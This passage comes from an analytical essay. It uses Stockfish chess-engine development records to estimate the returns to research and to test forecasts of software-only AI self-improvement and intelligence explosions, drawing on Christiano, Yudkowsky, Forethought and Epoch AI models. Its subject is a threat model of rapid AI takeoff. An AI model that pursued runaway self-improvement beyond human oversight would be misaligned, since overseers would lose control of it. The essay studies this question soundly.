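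The agreement is misleading, because the two rates compound differently. The law of motion uses continuous growth rates, so 55 per cent a year multiplies efficiency by e^(0.55 × 8), or 81, in eight years. The conversion formula gives a similar figure. Stockfish's developers put the gap between these two versions at 631 points, which converts to a factor of e^(631/142.987), or 83. The study's growth rate therefore implies about two and a half times the saving that Hippke measured.

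If the 32-fold saving is right, 631 points correspond to five doublings of about 126 points each, and r falls to 0.65. Hippke's test and the developers' matches used different opponents, time limits and openings, so part of the disagreement may come from the ratings.

A comparison of two later versions suggests the opposite. The developers matched Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 and gave the older version extra time. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to match Stockfish 17, consistent with the claim in the version 17 release notes that users could analyse games at least six times faster. In one-minute games, Stockfish 14 was still behind with eight times as much time, and the developers estimated that it would need about 16 times as much to break even.

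With equal time, Stockfish 17 led the earlier release by 164 points in the one-minute games, which is a saving of only a factor of 3 under the conversion formula. If the true factor is 16, each doubling was worth about 41 points. The two releases were a little over three years apart, so efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 87 per cent a year in the longer games and 56 per cent in the shorter ones.

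So the Elo value of a doubling may have fallen over the years. The developers also measured the gain from a 20 per cent time advantage in five-second games. It was 33 to 38 points for Stockfish 7, depending on the openings, and about 25 for Stockfish 15. In another set of tests, however, the gain changed little, from 31 points for Stockfish 5 to 29 for Stockfish 17.1.

If the value did fall, a fixed constant makes early efficiency gains look too large and recent ones too small. Research would then have become harder more slowly than the study estimated, so β would be lower and r higher. Nobody has refitted the law with a changing exchange rate, and the available matches differ too much from each other to provide one. But they make it hard to say with confidence whether r is above or below 1.

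### What a test count measures

The study measures research input by the number of computer tests, not hours of thought. A developer might spend a month on a new search method and test it once, or spend ten minutes changing a number and test twenty values. A test of 20,000 games also counts the same as one of 260,000.

A gain half as large takes four times as many games to detect, so as gains shrink, the computation per test can grow even if the number of tests doesn't. If growth has been steady since early 2013, the totals for April 2015 and November 2026 imply that donated processor time grew at a continuous rate of about 32 per cent a year. That is faster than the 23 per cent growth in tests, though the periods differ. The 32 per cent figure excludes increases in processor speed.

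If another measure of research input grows k times as fast as the number of tests, r is divided by k. For processor time, k is about 1.4, which lowers r to about 0.6. Using developers' working hours could raise r instead. If those hours grew only half as fast as the number of tests, r would be about 1.65, but nobody has published a record of them.

Erdil and colleagues raise a similar problem about whose work to count. A narrow measure would include only people working on the leading engines, while a broad one would include everyone who researches game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow measure usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a lower r for the same progress.

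## What the record implies for self-improvement by software alone

Stockfish doesn't do its own research. People write the patches, volunteers' computers test them, and a stronger engine doesn't speed up either. Self-improvement would close this loop, and Epoch AI uses the law of motion to work out what would follow. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. If A is the amount of research they get from each unit of computation, research input is

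I = c × A

Substituting this into the law of motion gives

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × (c × A)^λ = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

θ and c stay fixed, so growth depends only on A^(λ − β). Better software makes further gains harder to find, but it also increases the amount of research done. If λ is larger than β (r above 1), the extra research more than offsets the added difficulty, and growth speeds up. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, growth slows.

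For Stockfish, λ − β is 0.392 − 0.476, or −0.084. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies its growth rate by 2^(−0.084), or 0.94, a cut of about 6 per cent. After ten doublings, efficiency is 1,024 times higher and growing at 56 per cent of its original rate.

The table compares this with other cases, all with Stockfish's value of β. It measures time in units of the first doubling.

| | Change in growth rate per doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
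|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, constant research input | −28% | 4% of the original | 67 |
| Feedback, r = 0.825 | −6% | 56% | 13 |
| Feedback, r = 1 | none | 100% | 10 |
| Feedback, r = 1.2 | +7% | 193% | 7.6 |

For a thousandfold gain, whether there is feedback matters more than whether r is above or below the threshold. With r at 0.825, the ten doublings take less than twice as long as with r at 1.2, but a fifth as long as with no feedback. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* inferred from chess that future AI algorithms could use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better, which makes a thousandfold gain the top of its range.

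The threshold matters more over longer periods. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 6 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 16 times the length of the first. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so r would have to fall at some point. With r below 1, the law has the opposite flaw, because growth slows but never stops. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this a by-product of the simple power law in such models.

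How fast growth accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone doesn't determine it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use average estimates from three areas of AI research, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

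The ratio r in this example is about 1.39. With the same ratio but Stockfish's β, λ would be 0.66, and the tenfold acceleration would take nearly three years. The faster result depends on a λ above 1, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. For tests of Stockfish, λ was only 0.39.

### Which chess figure fits a fixed stock of computers

These calculations assume that software would keep improving in the same way if computers stopped getting faster. The chess matches suggest it might not, because part of the newer engines' advantage appears only on bigger machines.

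How much of the gain would remain depends partly on how developers use it. They can run more copies of a system of the same quality, each on less computation, or use all their computation to run a better system. Chan and colleagues model both cases. They assume that a better system adds to research in proportion to its gain in training efficiency, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

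In the invented example from earlier, the gain on fixed hardware is 7 if the old machine runs several copies at the old program's strength, or 32 if it runs one copy of the new program at full strength. The factor of 1,000 requires the new machine.

For Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, the two figures are much further apart. Stockfish needs about a tenth of the Pentium's computation to match Rebel, so the Pentium could run ten copies of Stockfish at Rebel's level. In chess, though, one better player is worth much more than ten copies of a weaker one. A single copy of Stockfish using all of the Pentium's computation would play at about 3,070, a level Rebel didn't reach even with 200 times as much computation. Ten times the computation would add perhaps 120 to 250 points to Rebel, far less than the 655 gained by replacing it with Stockfish on the same machine.

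So some of the gain that Christiano classifies as adaptation to bigger computers could also have improved play on the old computer. That gain would help self-improvement if research depends mainly on the ability of the best researcher, but much less if it depends on the number of researchers.

A real hardware freeze in 1995 would also have limited development compute. Stockfish's programmers would have had neither Fishtest's thousands of years of processor time nor the computers to train NNUE. But they would have spent those years optimising for a Pentium, which nobody does now.

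For a given research effort, r is proportional to the logarithm of the efficiency gain. Stockfish 13's gain over Rebel is about 800-fold (10^2.9) on modern hardware but tenfold (10^1) at Rebel's 1990s strength, so using only the smaller gain would cut r to about a third. If Rebel searched faster on the Pentium than Hippke assumed, the smaller gain is 70- to 150-fold, and r keeps 64 to 75 per cent of its value.

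But the estimate of r comes from Stockfish between 2013 and 2023. For Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, the two gains were 32 and roughly 27, which reduces r only from 0.83 to 0.78. Those versions are just eight years apart, though, and a longer freeze might look more like the Rebel case.

Epoch AI notes more generally that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster computers let researchers explore more complex ideas. If so, software progress could slow once hardware stops improving, even if r was above 1 in the past. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the related possibility that a few innovations that help more at larger scales account for much of the measured software gain in AI.

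### Christiano's reading and Yudkowsky's

Christiano wanted the chess experiment because of a debate about takeoff, the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI far beyond them. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, who expects this transition to be abrupt.

Christiano's argument starts from his 1995 comparison, in which modern software saved a factor of 50 and modern hardware saved a factor of well over 1,000. If AI is similar, a project that improves only its software would need a very long research lead to make up for having far fewer computers than its rivals.

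He also argued that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard. Go seems the obvious counterexample. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano noted that DeepMind's self-play program was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, this was 16 years of progress in five years. After allowing for hardware and for inflated self-play ratings, he guessed the program was about ten years ahead of schedule.

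Christiano argued that very few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind, so a well-funded team could find large gains quickly. He expected progress in AI to be smoother because AI research already attracts enormous investment. Chess fits this pattern, since it had much more development effort than Go, and its largest recent jump, the switch to NNUE, was worth only a little more than a year of average progress.

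In the fastest takeoff Christiano found plausible, AI capability doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, after which the next doublings take six months and then three. He thought this unlikely but coherent. He also agreed that if AI improved AI as quickly as AlphaZero learned to play, takeoff would be extremely fast.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions, and k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, built in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

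At k = 1 the number of neutrons stays constant, but at r = 1 efficiency keeps growing exponentially. Self-improvement can continue even when r is slightly below 1. With Stockfish's r of 0.825, efficiency would still grow roughly as the twelfth power of time.

The argument for k below 1, which Yudkowsky sets out and rejects, is that most hard problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts work w into improving itself would gain only log(w), and applying that gain to further self-improvement would add almost nothing. Chess seems to fit this pattern, since each doubling of computation adds at most a roughly constant number of Elo points.

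Elo is a logarithmic scale, so each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. The shape of a rating curve therefore can't show how useful an improvement would be for further research.

Yudkowsky's main reply is based on evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence didn't require exponentially more selection. He adds that human inventors could never use their discoveries to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their own low-level algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so its growth should be much faster than growth in human history.

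If AI research were like work on Stockfish, a rough estimate from the law of motion is that, with this reinvestment, each doubling would cut growth by 6 per cent instead of 28 per cent. So Yudkowsky is right that history without reinvestment understates what a self-improving system could do. But at the central estimate for Stockfish, reinvestment isn't quite enough to make growth accelerate.

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Carl Shulman argued that hardware had contributed more than software, partly because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo given any reasonable amount of extra computing power. If it couldn't, the new algorithm's contribution can't be measured by how much hardware it saves.

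Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and that returns fall steeply beyond it. Xu suggested that new algorithms are only moderately better within an old algorithm's range, and that they mainly extend the range so that more computing power continues to help. On this view, hardware accounts for most of the progress, because the growth in computing power is larger than the gain from using it more efficiently. Kosoy doubted that the relation between computation and performance would stay so regular across very different algorithms.

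The comparison between Rebel and Stockfish 13 provides some support for Kosoy. The estimated ratings imply that Stockfish would score about 98 points in 100 games against Rebel on the same Pentium. A project that brought Stockfish 13 back to the 1990s could therefore have matched the leaders with much less computing power, as Christiano said, or used the same hardware and beaten them almost every time. Christiano's factor of 50 measures only the first option.

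Even so, Stockfish 13's advantage took many people decades to develop, using much faster computers for testing. It shows that old computers could have run far better software, but not that a single project could have written that software quickly without faster computers.

### When research needs computers as well

The equation I = c × A treats research as thinking alone. AI developers also need computers to run experiments, and if those become the bottleneck, a million extra researchers might achieve very little. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity formula:

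F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research input, K is the computation available for experiments, L is the research labour, and a is the weight on computation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computation. At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = K^a × L^(1 − a).

Suppose the weights are equal, and computation and labour both start at 1. AI then multiplies the labour while the computation for experiments stays fixed. Research input rises to these values:

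| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Upper limit | 2 | 16 | none | none |

If σ is below 1, research input can never pass a fixed ceiling. The ceiling may be quite high when σ is close to 1, but once research input nears it, more labour hardly helps. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive the conditions for accelerating growth in the long run in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With σ above 1, growth can accelerate if λ is larger than β, as before. With σ equal to 1, λ times labour's share of the weight has to be larger than β. With σ below 1, growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could make it accelerate without AI.

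At Stockfish's values, with σ equal to 1 and half the weight on computation, each doubling would slow growth by 18 per cent instead of 6. After ten doublings, growth would be at 14 per cent of its original rate.

Erdil and colleagues measured research input for Stockfish by counting tests, so most of that input is computation. A better engine doesn't shorten the tests, since their time limits are fixed. If AI took over the research on the same computers, it could hardly run more tests, so it would have to choose better patches.

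The developers kept only about one in 65 of the changes they tested for Stockfish 15, so an AI that never proposed a bad patch could find up to 65 times as many good ones with the same number of tests. The true limit is lower, because Fishtest rejects bad patches early and good ones take more games. At that limit, research input would stop growing unless the AI found a way to test patches with less compute or found ideas that gained more per test.

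Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain", has argued that better software would also relieve this bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he wrote with Daniel Eth, points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper as well. If doubling efficiency doubles both the research labour and the number of experiments that the same computers can run, then

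F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L)

This holds for every value of σ, so the condition for acceleration is again r above 1, however poorly labour can replace computation.

The argument is weaker if useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs. Developers would use each efficiency gain to train a better model with the same amount of computation, so a fixed stock of computers could not run more of these experiments as software improved. Chan and colleagues suggest several ways around this limit, including better predictions from small experiments and algorithmic ideas that don't need experiments.

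### Attempts to measure the substitution

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are easy to swap, companies should have bought much more computation per researcher, and they did. Their estimate of 2.58 would mean that research labour can replace computation quite well.

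They then measured computation by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the largest current models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew. This gave an estimate of −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. A negative value is impossible in the model, and zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second estimate, but its data are weak. They knew the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, so they applied that figure to every company and year, which comes close to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and in September 2026 Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on computing as mixed. They want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people,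 experiments and AI researchers.

A model from October 2026 adds another possible bottleneck. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI can do only some research tasks at first, and people do the rest. As the technology improves, the same computers do more work on the tasks that AI can handle, and fewer tasks remain for people. When tasks are hard to substitute for each other, the slower of these two processes limits research. Growth accelerates only if

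λ × min(η, μ/(1 − σ)) > β

Here η measures how fast effective computation grows as the technology improves, μ measures how fast the human share of tasks shrinks, and σ now measures how well one task can replace another. If η is 1, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.5, the smaller term is 0.5, so r would have to be above 2 for growth to accelerate. Chess can't provide a value for μ, because a stronger engine doesn't take over any of its programmers' tasks.

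### How much the forecasts rest on games

The most detailed forecast of software-only self-improvement is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Their median value of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates after AI takes over research.

The starting point for their r is computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjust this figure in several steps:

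| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes systems more capable: multiply by 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training: multiply by 1.45 | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Size of available hardware stays fixed: multiply by 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Further gains become harder to find by 2030: subtract 0.5 | 1.2 |

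The factor of 9/16 corrects for software adapted to bigger computers. Epoch AI had found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months when measured by the computation needed for a fixed level of performance. The corresponding factors from chess range from about a third for Rebel to 0.95 for recent versions of Stockfish, a very wide range that includes 9/16.

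None of the figures in the table comes from games. The earlier Forethought report lists efficiency doubling times of 4 months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota 2, but gives most weight to language models.

If Forethought had started from Stockfish's 0.825 and made the same adjustments, it would have arrived at about 0.7, below the threshold. With the chess factors in place of 9/16, the result would be between 0.4 and 1.2. This is only a rough check, because most of the adjustments apply to training AI models, while Stockfish's r measures the efficiency of play. Still, chess data could move the median to either side of 1.

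Forethought's forecast depends only partly on r. It also assumes that software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, as soon as AI takes over the research. This is a one-time jump from having far more researchers, and it can happen whether r is above or below 1.

In the model, r also falls steadily to zero as software approaches a limit between 6 and 16 powers of ten away. With the median values, r drops to 1 a sixth of the way there, after about a 70-fold gain in training efficiency. By then progress would be at most about a third faster than just after the initial jump, so in the median case the jump matters far more than the feedback. The most extreme outcomes need both a high r and a distant limit.

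Forethought puts the chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20 per cent. These are years of progress at the recent overall pace. Forethought attributes half of that pace to software, so three years of progress would take six years' worth of software gains. Forethought sets σ to 1 in its model and calls this an important assumption. In another version of the model, developers must use part of each software gain to shorten their training runs, but the overall conclusion is the same.

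In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, investment pays for more computers and for research on both hardware and software, so the model doesn't forecast progress on a fixed stock of computers. Like the law of motion, it assumes that gains become harder to find. It combines hardware and software into a single quantity called effective compute, and *GATE* acknowledges that this leaves out how an algorithm's benefit can vary with scale. The model therefore can't represent the gap between the gain at Rebel's level in the 1990s and the gain at today's level.

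Chan and colleagues use newer estimates than Forethought's starting point, and these don't come from games either. Anson Ho and Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though in two of them the 90 per cent range extends below 1. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew quickly over the period these estimates cover, so r would probably be lower on fixed hardware. They add that the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training, so the true value could be higher.

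All these models also assume a single feedback loop. Ord argues that self-improvement would involve many loops, some taking months and others decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains quickly if the rest stayed the same. Ord's example is an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns the software around its own model but never changes the model.

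AlphaZero's training is a similar loop. Better networks produced better practice games, which trained better networks, on a fixed set of chips and within hours. But AlphaZero never changed its own learning method. People found the later efficiency gains, such as KataGo's 50-fold reduction in training computation, and Stockfish's r describes that slower loop of human research.

Estimating r is especially hard when research input and efficiency aren't growing steadily, as Stockfish's early burst showed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research under those conditions as an open problem. If AI took over most research within a few years, research input would rise much faster than in any of the records behind these estimates, including Stockfish's.

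## How far game engines resemble AI research

An estimate of r from Stockfish helps forecast AI progress only if work on chess engines resembles AI research. The two differ in several ways, most of which make progress look easier in chess than it would be in AI.

Stockfish's developers have always aimed to win more games, and a computer can score any change by playing some. AI developers usually rely on benchmarks, which stop being useful once models score near the top. Developers can also tune a model for a benchmark without making it much more useful elsewhere, which makes Epoch AI's Anson Ho slightly more sceptical of fast measured progress. Easy, reliable scoring lets a project try thousands of small ideas and keep the few that work, so chess overstates what the same effort would achieve where scoring is harder. The bias is smaller for training methods, because a computer can also score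 how well a model predicts text. A fixed goal also limits Stockfish's developers, who can't switch to another task when they run out of easy gains, as AI researchers can.

Chess engines also have far fewer people working on them than AI does. If neglected fields have more easy gains left, as Christiano argued about Go, extra effort should bring higher returns in chess than in AI, which already employs many thousands of people. Small projects can also borrow a lot from others. Stockfish borrowed NNUE and used Leela's data, which makes its own developers look more productive than they were.

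Work on Stockfish is easy to divide because developers can test hundreds of small patches separately. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. If AI research is harder to divide than chess programming, Stockfish gives too optimistic a picture here too.

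The amount of computation each experiment needs may matter most. Confirming a patch worth one Elo point takes 104 days of processor time, or roughly 10^17 operations at ten billion a second. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training a notable language model in 2023 took 1.3 × 10^22, about 100,000 times more. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, but Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Stockfish's developers have the same problem, but their longer test games take only six times as much computation as the short ones. Extrapolating from chess therefore overestimates how much AI researchers could discover with a fixed stock of computers.

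Perfect play sets a ceiling on how strong game engines can get, and AI has no comparable ceiling in sight. This difference has the opposite effect, because frequent draws between strong engines shrink the measured Elo gains and make estimates of r based on them too low. The ceiling distorts compute savings less, because programmers can keep cutting the computation needed for a given level of play even when engines can't get much stronger.

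Nobody has measured how large these biases are, so they can't be netted into a single correction to r.

### Where the gains in language models came from

Researchers have made the same split between algorithms and computing power for language models. A 2024 study led by Ho estimated from data on hundreds of models that algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computation used for training grew about ten million times, or seven powers of ten. A factor of 22,000 is 4.3 powers of ten, so algorithms supplied 38 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

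Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, and the method for representing each word's position in a sentence. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

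The components also overlapped, as the search techniques in Crafty did. Multiplying the separate gains since the older LSTM design predicts a saving of 21.7 times, but the full set of changes saved only 7.9 times. The study then added estimates from other research for improvements it hadn't tested:

- a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text
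- up to 3 for better training data
- about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units

That brings the total to about 76, still 290 times short of 22,000.

All of those experiments used small models, so Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained modern Transformers, Transformers with several newer components reverted to older versions, and LSTMs, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The two kinds of Transformer improved at nearly the same rate as computation increased. LSTMs improved more slowly, so the Transformers' advantage over them grew.

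Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following gains:

| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes whose value doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row is a change in how developers divide computation between model size and data. Influential advice from 2020 was to put most extra computation into larger models, but a 2022 study found that model size and data should grow equally. Following the older advice loses little efficiency in small training runs and more in large ones. Nobody knows how closely most developers followed either rule, so the factor of 3.7 is hypothetical.

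The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain, and both are worth more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with only 10^16 operations of training, all the algorithmic progress of the period could amount to a factor of just 20, less than the factor of 32 from ten years of Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips. When algorithmic progress is combined with the seven powers of ten in computing power, algorithms contributed 34 per cent of the total gain at 2023 budgets but only 16 per cent at the small scale.

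These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, and 2023 budgets are five orders of magnitude larger. The study's first version, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated to 2025 budgets. According to Epoch AI, it estimated a total gain of more than 20,000 times at 10^23 operations, six times the revised total at 2023 budgets. The main conclusion is more robust, because the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured gain if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends is 25 per cent larger or smaller.

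LSTMs may also scale better than the experiments suggest. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap between the two.

### Fixed capability and the frontier

Image recognition shows a similar gap between two measures of progress. Hernandez and Brown compared later networks with AlexNet and found that efficiency doubled about every 16 months, a 44-fold gain over seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to networks with many different levels of performance and found a doubling every 9 months, which would give a gain of about 650-fold over the same period.

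After a few years, matching AlexNet was a modest goal that each new method could reach with a smaller training run. The 16-month figure therefore leaves out most of the benefit of methods that help mainly in large runs. The 9-month figure includes that benefit, because the best networks kept using more computation. But the two studies also used different data and research methods, so scale may explain only part of the difference between the figures.

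In chess, Christiano's two matches separate the same effects. The match at the old engine's level corresponds to the 16-month figure, while the one at the new engine's level also counts adaptation to hardware. The table compares the two kinds of gain in several fields:

| Comparison | Gain at the older level or small scale | Gain at the newer level or large scale | First gain as a share of the second, on a logarithmic scale |
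|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 | 10 times | 800 times | 34% |
| Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 27 times | 32 times | 95% |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44 times | 650 times | 58% |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 20 times | 3,360 times | 37% |

Rebel's share could be as high as 75 per cent, because its speed on the old computer is uncertain. The language-model row compares two training budgets, whereas the other rows compare levels of performance. Even so, in every case except the two versions of Stockfish, which are only eight years apart, a large part of the measured software gain appears only with more computation or at a higher level of performance. A forecast for a fixed stock of computers therefore shouldn't include the whole gain.

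More recent estimates for language models seem to break this pattern. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates under which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of three to four a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a much faster fall, by a factor of 16 to 60 a year at a fixed capability. It tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that each set a new low for the training computation used to reach a given score.

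One likely reason is that later developers can use existing larger models. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3 per cent of the training computation. Such comparisons usually leave out the computation that went into the larger model. Stockfish's networks benefit in the same way from positions that Leela evaluated.

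Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but somebody has to train the large model first. An AI developer with a fixed stock of computers could use distillation to run more copies of its best system, though not necessarily to train a better one. The MIRI rate is therefore more relevant to how quickly competitors catch up than to how quickly the leading developer can advance.

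Ho's best guess, in a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, is that software progress overall makes training ten times more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. At tenfold a year, training would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that changes in network design can explain so much, because the two models' designs aren't that different. Better data probably explains much of the rest. Developers now filter their training text heavily, write some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data.

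The new estimates have opposing implications for software-only self-improvement. A tenfold yearly gain instead of a threefold one roughly doubles the growth rate used to estimate r. But if much of that gain came from larger training runs, the estimates of r overstate the effect of research effort. Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

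Better data might avoid part of this limit. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved in the previous year without much growth in training computation, and better data explains that more easily than greater scale does. Chess offers little guidance because a chess program can generate endless games and use the rules to determine who won. Language-model developers have no such supply of data for most of the tasks they care about.

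### Experiments with AI researchers

AI systems now do some of this research themselves, but data from companies is hard to interpret because staff, models and computing power have all been growing. Epoch AI examined contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Collaborators added code representing very high effort on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later.

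The increase suggests that AI helped programmers finish more large pieces of work. It doesn't show how much the extra code improved OpenAI's models, and a fourfold rise in such days doesn't mean that research rose fourfold. The programmers also had better models, which OpenAI had trained while its stock of computers was growing. Their output might have risen less if that stock had stayed fixed.

A small experiment by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is closer to a test of software alone. In his system, autoresearch, an AI agent looks for ways to train a language model faster. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy applied 20 of the agent's changes to a larger, though still fairly small, model and sped up its training by 11 per cent. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, ran the system overnight on a company model and reported a 19 per cent improvement after 37 experiments.

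An 11 per cent speed-up spread evenly over 20 changes is about 0.5 per cent per change. A 0.5 per cent speed-up would add roughly 0.7 Elo points to Stockfish in its developers' longer games, so each change was about as large an improvement as an ordinary Stockfish patch. Growth in computing power can't explain the result if the comparison used the same hardware. The result shows that some gains carry over to a larger model, but that model was still far smaller than the leading ones.

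### Chess engines written by AI

The most direct comparison between a language model and Stockfish's human developers is a 2025 experiment by the programmer Jost Triller. In the forum discussion *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* (Matovic and Triller, 2025), Triller describes using a language model to propose and write patches for Stockfish. Scripts submitted the patches to a separate testing system, and Triller entered the successful ones in Fishtest by hand.

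By 21 July 2025, the model had produced roughly 500 potential patches. Three had passed Fishtest's shorter test, and none had passed the longer one. About two weeks later, one did:

| Result of the longer test | |
|---|---|
| Games | 321,012 |
| Wins for the patched version | 82,891 |
| Losses | 81,995 |
| Draws | 156,126 |

The patched version scored 50.14 per cent, a lead of about one Elo point. The margin of error is about 0.6 Elo when the games are scored in pairs, so the improvement is very probably real. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because tests that stop on good results tend to overstate gains.

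The model succeeded once in at least 500 attempts, while about one in 65 of the developers' own changes to version 15 succeeded. The comparison is rough, because with a single success the model's true rate could be as high as one in 90, and because Stockfish was probably harder to improve by 2025 than when the developers were working on version 15. Triller called the process trial and error, and said that humans do the same with a better success rate. AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025.

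Playing 321,012 of the longer games at the usual speeds takes about 670 days on one processor core, regardless of who wrote the patch. Both versions had the same thinking time, so the measured gain didn't come from growth in computing power, though that growth made it practical to check such a small gain.

Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, tested whether AI agents can build whole engines. Between February and April 2026, they used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to produce 34 engines in 17 programming languages, ranging from Java to Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. For the 29 engines in the main study, the person instructing the agents could report errors or ask for a stronger engine, but couldn't suggest an algorithm.

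Most of the engines then played the same five reference opponents, with two minutes a side plus one second per move. The strongest, written in Java, reached 2,096 Elo, with an error of 132. The strongest Rust engine built from scratch reached 1,989. At a standard price for the AI's input and output, engines in ordinary languages typically cost $2 to $30, while those in harder languages cost $60 to $480.

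Hippke estimated Rebel 6's rating on a modern machine at 2,689, nearly 600 points above the best of these engines. The rating scales differ, but the agents' engines were probably weaker than a good 1990s program on the same hardware. However, the study wasn't an attempt at record strength, and development usually stopped once progress had levelled off. The agents also wrote fresh code using standard methods, such as alpha-beta search and transposition tables, that chess programmers had published long before, so the study doesn't measure new discoveries.

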